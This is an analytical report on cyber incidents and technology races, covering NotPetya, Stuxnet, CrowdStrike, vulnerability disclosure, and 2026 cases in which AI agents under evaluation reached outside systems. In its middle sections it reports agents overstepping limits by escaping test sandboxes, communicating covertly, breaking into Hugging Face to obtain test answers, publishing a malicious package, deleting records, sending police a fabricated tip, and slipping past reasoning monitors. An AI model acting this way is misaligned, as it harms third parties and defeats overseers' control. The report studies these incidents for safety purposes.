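It is harder to say whether the damage to foreign companies' Ukrainian offices was spillover. Merck received the malicious updates through its own server in Ukraine. The attackers had chosen a program that foreign firms also used there, and for weeks they could collect information from infected networks, so they very likely knew that some of the computers belonged to multinationals. The damage in those offices therefore looks like part of the attack, or at least a known side effect. The damage to Merck's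 factories and laboratories in other countries is more plausibly spillover, which is consistent with the White House's description of the attack as "reckless and indiscriminate".

Insurers and their customers went to court over whether NotPetya was an act of war. Merck's 26 "all risks" property policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Eight insurers, with about $700 million at stake, argued that "hostile" covers anything a state does out of ill will. Their consultant had concluded that the attackers very likely worked for Russia.

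Merck won in the trial court in 2021 and on appeal in 2023. The Appellate Division held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software, even if a government was behind it. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the trial judge had noted that the insurers knew about cyberattacks but had not updated their wording.

The older cases that the judges reviewed suggest that Merck would not have won just because the damage was spillover. In one, a flare drifted onto a milk-processing plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and set it on fire. Nobody had aimed at the plant, but the court let the insurer refuse to pay because the flare came from a military operation. The New Jersey judges distinguished NotPetya from these cases by describing it as wholly outside any armed conflict or military objective. That description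 is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement, which tied the attack to the conflict in Ukraine. The rule that exclusions must be read narrowly is a stronger basis for the ruling.

The ruling did not establish which cyberattacks a war exclusion might cover, and no higher court has decided the question. Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Mondelēz and Zurich had settled a similar case on the day their trial was expected to close, as Wood (2022) reported in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*. An insurance broker quoted in The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* said NotPetya had convinced insurers that their war exclusions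 were unfit for purpose, and Lloyd's of London led an effort to rewrite them. Clearer exclusions would make premiums easier to set but could leave victims of the next such attack to pay for the damage themselves.

### Stuxnet and CrowdStrike

Stuxnet spread about as widely as WannaCry but did far less harm. It was a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* reports that by September 2010 the worm had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries, with about 60% of them in Iran.

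Every Stuxnet infection started outside the Natanz plant, although early accounts said the worm had escaped from it. Symantec's researchers worked this out from the log Stuxnet kept of the computers it had passed through. Grooten (2014) explained in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* that the attackers first infected five Iranian organisations with links to the nuclear programme, to reach computers that were not connected to the internet. Errors and design flaws then let the worm spread widely from one of the five, a company called Behpajooh.

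Symantec called the extra infections unintentional side effects, but also suggested that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach the target. Most of the infected computers suffered little because Stuxnet looked for one particular industrial control system and sabotaged only that. This precision took a lot of preparation. Symantec guessed that the attackers needed the plant's design documents, a copy of its equipment for testing, and five to ten core developers for about six months. A worm that wrecks every computer it reaches needs much less preparation. Spreading so widely also hurt the attackers because it led to Stuxnet's discovery.

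The largest of these failures involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a regular update, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The company's Falcon program looks for signs of hacking and runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. According to The Independent, Falcon expected 20 input fields and the update had 21. Help Net Security reported in *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* that more than 8.5 million Windows computers failed. That is roughly 40 times the audit office's count for WannaCry. Passengers were stuck at airports in many places. By 29 July about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

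NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure both arrived through updates that customers had good reason to trust. WannaCry hit people who had not installed an update. Smith was right to advise people afterwards to keep their computers patched, but installing updates also exposes them to faulty or malicious ones. Suppliers can reduce that risk by sending each update to a small share of customers first. This would probably have caught CrowdStrike's error after thousands of crashes rather than millions, but it would have done little against NotPetya, because the attackers had been hiding code in the updates for weeks before they struck.

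### Should governments keep flaws secret?

A government that finds a flaw in common software can either tell the manufacturer, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament", because rival states would go on using theirs. Bossert said that the exploits the United States keeps sometimes help it identify attackers and warn companies that they have been hacked.

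Smith compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and proposed an international rule requiring governments to report flaws to manufacturers. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that America's own critical systems contained the vulnerable software (Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*). The NSA knew this, and one former employee said that if a target had used the exploit against the US, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

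The United States weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The NSA once made such decisions internally, but in 2014 the White House started a new review with other agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. The Trump administration later made more of the rules public. Officials have said that the government discloses about 90% of the flaws it finds. That figure is a poor measure of risk because it counts a minor bug the same as EternalBlue.

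Official numbers are scarce. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws that the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023. If the 90% figure still held, the government would have kept about four. But according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, loopholes exempt some flaws from review, and the government had not released the reports it owed for earlier years. The government also does not know how many of the 39 flaws manufacturers have fixed. Encouragingly, ten of the 39 came from earlier years, so reviewers do sometimes change their minds about a flaw they had kept.

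Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, which makes the attack weaker evidence for disclosing flaws to vendors. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the process had worked but that senior officials had failed to warn the public how serious the flaw was. But Microsoft was warned only after EternalBlue was stolen. If the Shadow Brokers had published it in 2014, many more computers would have been vulnerable and Microsoft might have had no patch ready.

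Disclosing every flaw would sacrifice intelligence, so it is better to focus on the few that a worm could exploit in software used worldwide. Spies also value these flaws most, and an agency that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep them too long. The NSA gained intelligence from EternalBlue, but British hospitals bore much of the harm, and no member of the review represents foreign users. A deadline would help. For example, an agency could keep such a flaw for a year and then have to win a new vote to keep it longer. AI models that find software flaws strengthen the case for a short deadline, because they make it more likely that someone else will discover the same flaw.

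### What carries over to AI model weights

Model weights are as easy to copy as EternalBlue was, and as hard to recover once stolen. A thief can also adapt them by fine-tuning, much as WannaCry's developers adapted the exploit.

A stolen model is harder to neutralise than a stolen exploit. Microsoft could repair the flaw behind EternalBlue, and a patched computer was safe from that exploit, although a former NSA analyst told CyberScoop that spies and criminals would use it for years. A model's abilities do not depend on one flaw in somebody else's product, so a developer that discovers a theft has no single manufacturer to warn. Defenders would have to fix each weakness the model helped its new owners find. The argument for disclosing flaws does not apply to model weights, because publishing them would give everyone the tool without repairing anything.

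In other ways, model weights are less dangerous than EternalBlue. EternalBlue worked from an ordinary computer, whereas the largest models need many expensive chips, which would stop most amateurs but not a state. Weights also do not copy themselves across the internet as a worm does, although AI agents did get into outsiders' systems in 2026.

The CrowdStrike outage is the closer comparison for a model that stays on its developer's servers while thousands of organisations use it. A bad update could change the model's behaviour for all of them on the same day. The developer could restore the old version just as quickly, but it could not undo what customers' systems had already done with the faulty one.

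## AI agents that reached outsiders' systems by accident

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act over many steps. In 2026, several agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were testing broke into other organisations' computers, or tried to, although no human had told them to attack those targets.

The operators blamed badly configured tests, which left open a path to the internet or gave the agent careless instructions, and the models themselves, which worked around restrictions when they could not finish a task. The second problem is harder to fix because nobody yet knows how to reliably train unwanted behavior out of a model, whereas an engineer can quickly close an open path.

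### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack. The company did not know who was running the AI system, and reported the attack to the police.

Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well its models could hack, using versions without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the answers, and broke in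 to get them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a software service they all used. Agents in many of these runs were supposed to work alone and offline, but by 26 May one of them had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, a security incident began when heavy use by the agents knocked the service out. The people who led the response did not know how much the agents were communicating. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

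noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, more than two-fifths of them on Saturday 11 July. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials for its databases, source code and internal messaging. They also obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models and datasets its users rely on. This was partly luck. As Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out, the agents had permission to change some of the company's source code, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released.

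Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's July statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true only in a narrow sense. According to OpenAI's later timeline, the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and concerned OpenAI's own network, which the agents were by then also attacking. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a criminal.

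The agents also took control of an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed to Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four public services, two of which they only read.

The attack on Hugging Face was an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it, although the agents broke in on purpose. OpenAI may well have been negligent, given what one of its teams had seen in May. While the attack was going on, Hugging Face had no way to tell whether a person had intended it. A foreign ministry in the same position might have suspected a hostile state.

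The defenders also ran into a dual-use problem, in the wider sense of a technology having both beneficial and harmful uses. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers instead.

### Was it the test or the models?

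There is good evidence for both explanations of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It also left out the standard instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. When researchers later added these to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

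The case against the models is stronger, though. OpenAI had closed off the test environment, and the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research prototype. Many agents already had the right answer and kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still the solution. Others refused to take part, so the test did not force every agent to behave badly.

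The models' behaviour seems to be the main cause of the break-in, and poor supervision the main reason it went on for days. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company made it after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in May nobody with the power to stop the runs understood what the internal team had seen.

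### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it found three break-ins within two days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its model Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. The tests were hacking exercises with a fictional target. Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

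Four of the six runs hit the same company, which shared its name with a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company's machine, found the real company online, and attacked it instead. The model recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In July, Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

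Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Claude had not been looking for this company. Anyone who installed the package became a victim, much as NotPetya reached companies through a program they trusted.

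In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the company was real. But when researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

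### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Claude had been told that everything it could reach was part of a simulation, and its written reasoning often repeated this. Six weeks later the company withdrew much of that defence, conceding that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs because its only evidence was the model's own account.

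The new explanation rests partly on experiments with Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that Claude was on the real internet, Mythos 5 mostly continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm.

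Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented most of the damage for that model, but it is unclear whether they would have done so for Mythos 5.

Anthropic still believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. That is very likely true, but Claude's behaviour was also a cause, since internet access explains only how it could reach outsiders, not why it attacked them. Blocking that access was not enough to stop OpenAI's agents from reaching outsiders' systems.

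Misconfigured tests also seem to be fairly common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a check of recent tests found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none let the models compromise outside systems. It also found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test software to reach outside resources.

Newer models did somewhat better in a simulated version of the exercise, which Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

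Anthropic's results give less reason than OpenAI's to trust monitors that read a model's reasoning. One such monitor at Anthropic would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led it, like the model, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

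Unlike the agents in these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was not supposed to be hacking anything when it did harm, or nearly did, with an ordinary web form on 18 July 2026. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it might have information about the case. The model also wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," and placed the sighting near the street named on the page. The page had no description of the killer.

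The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the delay was actually 81 days.

The delay did no known damage because the spam filter had already caught the tip. If the tip had been more convincing, the delay could have left detectives looking for an imaginary suspect for weeks, since only Anthropic could have told them that the witness didn't exist.

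Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other cases. Some involved websites run by American federal, state or local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got at data protected by a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of one of its own tools. Fortune reported that in a separate case a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic called the real-world effects minimal and much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Even so, it turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

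Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This explanation fits the case of the data behind a fee, and probably the forms on the government website. It fits the Philadelphia tip poorly, because Claude had no clear restriction to work around. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

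Careless instructions explain the tip better, but still not completely. An employee told to try out a few web pages would not need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. A rule against submitting forms would have stopped this tip, but the people who write such rules can't list everything a sensible person would know not to do.

### Unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident. AISI's *Incident Report* says it happened during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters, to find out what an attacker could do with the models. Its figure of 10 runs out of 122 comes from that test, not from a study of how often agents misbehave.

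The test ran from 25 to 28 July and used seven models and two challenges that imitated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 attempts. In one of them, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer. The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that the attempts against real people and organisations failed and that AISI knew of no harm.

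AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in and two days after Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. Even so, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had not expected behaviour this severe.

AISI found at least one unauthorised action on the internet in 10 of 122 attempts (8.2%) on these two challenges with this mixture of models. This rate does not measure how often agents do harm, since every attempt failed, or how often they misbehave in ordinary use, where they are rarely asked to hack anything and have their safety filters on.

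The average also hides large differences between models. Scientific American reports that most of the behaviour came from Mythos 5, with a couple of actions from GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose AISI divided the attempts evenly, giving each model about 17, and Mythos 5 accounted for eight of the ten bad runs. Its rate would be nearly half, while most of the other models would have a rate of zero. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why the 8.2% average is not a reliable estimate of any particular model's rate.

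Even for the same mixture of models, 122 attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4.5% to 14%.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 give a rate of about one in 23,500. This is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate, but the two rates are not a fair comparison of how the agents behaved. Many of Anthropic's runs probably had no working route to the internet, whereas AISI gave its agents one by design. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted failed attempts as well.

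The AISI case is harder to blame on a faulty configuration than Anthropic's break-ins, because AISI deliberately gave its models open internet access. The models chose targets that AISI had not approved, but AISI had combined hacking tasks, weakened filters and the open internet despite a recent public warning of what that could lead to. The agents did no damage, which seems due more to luck or their targets' caution than to the design of the test.

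### Which boundaries the agents crossed

None of these accidents is known to have crossed between the military and civilian sectors. Two companies and a civilian government institute operated the agents, and the known victims were companies, software developers and a city police force. Anthropic did not name the federal agencies in its October report, so there is a small doubt about whether all of them were civilian.

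It is harder to judge whether the accidents crossed a national border. Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris, and the agents collected credentials from its servers in four regions, so the harm probably did cross one. The malicious package could have been installed anywhere in the world. The Philadelphia tip stayed in the United States.

| Accident in 2026 | Reached a government body? | Crossed a border? | Known harm |
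|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face** | Not as far as is known | Probably | Private data and credentials taken, servers rebuilt |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name** | No | Unknown | User data taken, records deleted |
| **Claude Mythos 5's malicious package** | Unknown for most of the 15 systems | Possibly | One security company's database accessed |
| **The research model that stopped** | No | Unknown | One company's application breached |
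| **Early Claude Opus 4.6** | Unknown | Unknown | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
| **AISI's test** | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| **The Philadelphia tip** | Yes, a city police force | No | None known beyond the time police spent on it |
| **Other US government websites** | Yes, at federal, state and local level | No | Minimal, according to Anthropic |

On the grid of the two boundaries, the tip and the other American government cases belong in the cell where harm stays within one country and one sector. The Hugging Face break-in probably belongs in the cell where harm crosses a border but stays civilian. The accidents with no known harm are, strictly speaking, near-misses.

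The harm from the AI cases was small compared with that from NotPetya or the CrowdStrike failure. The Hugging Face break-in was the most extensive of them, and its main known harm was the work of investigation and repair. The company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in outside specialists, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. The company whose records Claude deleted may have suffered more in proportion to its size, but this is hard to judge without knowing how large it was or whether it had copies.

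The small total is not very reassuring, because the agents' narrow goals often limited the harm. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test. They had enough access to do far more damage to Hugging Face, and an agent with a different task, or a person deliberately misusing a similar model, might have done so.

This list is probably incomplete, like the published record of laboratory escapes. Hugging Face caught the agents with its own monitoring, but the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police did not know that a machine had written to them. Anthropic searched its records only because of OpenAI's admission, which came after Hugging Face had announced the attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the public might have learned of Anthropic's break-ins much later. The published cases come mainly from organisations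 that searched their records and chose to publish what they found.

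## Why competitors take risks that others bear

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers because of a test whose results only OpenAI wanted. Operators who keep the gains from a risky activity and leave much of the damage to others tend to take too much risk, and competition pushes them to take more.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing the same product. The first to release it earns $100 million and the other earns nothing. If both test it properly, they are equally likely to be first and the release is safe. A company that skips the tests will beat one that doesn't, but its release has an 8% chance of causing an accident that costs each company $500 million. If both skip the tests, they are again equally likely to be first, and only the winner releases anything. The table gives their expected earnings in millions of dollars.

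| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A −40, B 60 |
| **A skips the tests** | A 60, B −40 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping the tests, and the same goes for B. So both skip them and expect $10 million each, instead of the $50 million each they could expect if both tested. This happens because the winner gets the whole prize but pays for only half of the damage.

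If a court made the winner pay for all of it, skipping the tests would be worth $20 million against a careful rival, less than the $50 million from testing. Against a reckless rival, skipping would still be better, because it would earn $10 million on average and testing would earn nothing. Liability would therefore work only if each company trusted the other to test. The table also leaves out harm to anyone other than the two companies.

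### A race with three levels of knowledge

Real competitors have more choices than this. They can wait until they understand a technology better, or deploy a weaker version that they already understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), presents a model that includes both options and allows one competitor to be ahead of the other.

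In the model, two states want a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In every round, each state chooses a capability level, from 0 (deploying nothing) up to its own knowledge level. After each round, a state below knowledge level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

A state deploys fully if it uses the most capable version its knowledge allows, and partly if it stays one level below that. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or have no result. Full deployment is more likely to win because the version is more capable, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster because the state has had less time to learn about its newest version. This safety-performance trade-off disappears at knowledge level 3, where a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it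 without risk.

If the two states deploy at different capability levels, the more capable version goes first, and the other state's version goes only if the first attempt has no result. If they deploy at the same level, the order is random.

The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is the enmity between the two states. A disaster gives both −1. Since e is less than 1, each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, much as a government might prefer a rival's dominance to a nuclear war. If neither state ever wins or causes a disaster, each gets a small negative payoff.

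In the paper's main example, partial deployment has a 0.05 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of no result is 0.5 at capability level 1 and 0.05 at level 2, and a state has a 0.25 chance of learning more after each round. The risk of full deployment varies. If it is 0.15, a state's attempt has these chances:

| Choice | Wins | Causes a disaster | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader (knowledge 2) deploys fully** | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
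| **Leader deploys partly** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Laggard (knowledge 1) deploys fully** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Partial deployment would cut the leader's own risk of causing a disaster by two-thirds. But half the time it would have no result, and the laggard might then win or cause a disaster that hits them both. If e is 0.3 and the laggard is going to deploy, the leader's expected payoff is about −0.17 if it deploys fully and −0.27 if it deploys partially. So the leader deploys fully, in part to end the race before the laggard can do any damage.

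### When a safer technology causes more disasters

Risk compensation means acting more boldly because doing so has become safer, as the space shuttle's managers did once its boosters had a second seal. In the race model, this effect can be strong enough to make a safety improvement backfire.

Stafford and colleagues looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither state would gain by abandoning on its own. Where there were several, they took the one with the lowest overall risk, which is the chance that the race ends in disaster. At e = 0.3, that risk drops when full deployment becomes riskier than about 17%, and again at about 20%. Working the example through for a race that starts with one state ahead gives these figures:

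| Risk of a full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **15%** | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 16% |
| **18%** | Deploys partly | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| **22%** | Waits | Waits | Deploy partly | 4% |

The laggard causes the first drop. It can deploy only the riskiest version of the technology, and above about 17% it would rather wait and hope to catch up. The leader then no longer has to fear the laggard's attempt, so it can deploy partially.

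The second drop depends on what both states expect to happen if the laggard catches up. Below about 20%, each would deploy fully to get ahead. Above that, each prefers partial deployment as long as the other does too. The leader then has less to fear from losing its lead, so it stops deploying altogether and waits until it has mastered the technology.

Engineers who cut the risk of a full deployment from 22% to 15% would therefore raise the overall risk from 4% to 16%. Even if they cut the deployment risk almost to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the overall risk would be about 5%, slightly above the original 4%.

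The sharp jumps are partly a product of the model, which has only three levels of knowledge. The model also assumes that both states know the risks exactly. The planners of Starfish Prime expected about a hundredth of the radiation they got, and a state that underestimates a danger that badly won't be restrained by it. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers. Armed forces have held back fully autonomous weapons partly for fear of horrific mistakes, and a modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to go ahead while the weapons are still dangerous.

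Safety research still reduces risk when states would deploy their most powerful technology anyway, as bitter rivals may. It is most likely to backfire when enmity is low, because those states were already being careful. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share a safety finding until it greatly reduces the danger, which matters for any pact to share such knowledge. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version, to tempt states away from the more powerful one. Reducing enmity is safer, since in this model it never increases the lowest attainable risk.

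### The desperate laggard

In the model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. The runner most tempted to cheat is slightly behind and can't win otherwise. Two runners who are level each have a fair chance of winning honestly, and one who is far behind gives up.

The paper shows this with different values. Full deployment has an 11% risk of disaster, partial deployment has a 1% risk, and states learn slowly. If the less capable technology produces a win or a disaster 14% of the time, the laggard's attempt has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard still gambles when e is 0.9, because losing is then nearly as bad as a disaster. The leader can try every round with a 13% chance of winning, so a laggard that waits will almost certainly lose. The overall risk of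 disaster is about 41%.

If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the same capability with a 1% risk. Both states do so, and the overall risk falls to about 7%. If e were 0.5, the laggard would have waited in the first place, and the overall risk would be about 7% whether or not it caught up.

Stafford and colleagues are wary of concluding that other countries should help a desperate laggard catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Helping a laggard that is too weak to compete could make it just strong enough to be reckless, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two kinds apart.

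### What rivals know about each other

States usually hide their progress on a new weapon. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore compares races in which states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither side's.

In this model, each state starts with a given capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. Its performance is its capability minus that investment. The better performer is more likely to win, and only the winner deploys the technology. If the winner invested 0.9 in safety, deployment has a 90% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the level of enmity.

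The model also includes decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. If two equally capable states both invest 0.9 in safety and enmity is also 0.9, each can expect a payoff of about 0.50. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.7 when decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55% and its expected payoff falls to 0.43. When decisiveness is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 88% and its expected payoff to 0.63, so the state makes the cut.

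When states learn more about each other's capabilities, those that are far apart take fewer risks, because the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little to gain from recklessness. But states that are close cut their spending on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that the reduction in risk outweighs the increase unless the race is very decisive. In the example they chart, openness about capabilities reduces risk when decisiveness is below 6 and increases it above that. A state that knows only its own capability is most reckless when that capability is low, because its rival is probably stronger.

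They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the Americans hurried to build missiles of their own. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

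The atomic bomb is the example for decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on fission. By 1942 the figure was much clearer, and American spending on the bomb rose sharply. The project went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had once feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

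These cases show how the mechanism might work, but they are weak evidence for it. Teller's colleagues had calculated that the atmosphere was very unlikely to catch fire, and a bigger budget does not necessarily mean less safety. The paper also gets some of the history wrong, such as dating the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to 1982.

The two models seem to give opposite results for close races. In the first, catching up can make a laggard more careful, while in the second, rivals who know they are even may abandon safety. The results differ because states in the first model can wait. A laggard that catches up has learned to do the same thing with less risk, and may soon learn to do it with none. In the second model there is only one contest, and any increase in safety reduces performance. So a close race should be safer when developers expect to solve their safety problems soon, and more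 dangerous when they think a few weeks will decide the outcome.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also consider races in which the loser's attempts can cause a disaster. Risk is higher in these races because each state's care protects against only part of the danger. AI development resembles this version, since the agents that reached outsiders' systems in 2026 did so during training and tests, long before anyone had won the race.

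Experts on AI are similarly divided over speed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses whether a fast race to AGI would be stable. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, because companies are already cutting corners. The second model gives Kreps some support on openness, provided that the race is not too decisive, but none on speed.

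### Are states racing?

Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there is no AI arms race. On one standard definition, an arms race requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending by over 10% a year, instead of the normal 4 or 5%. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

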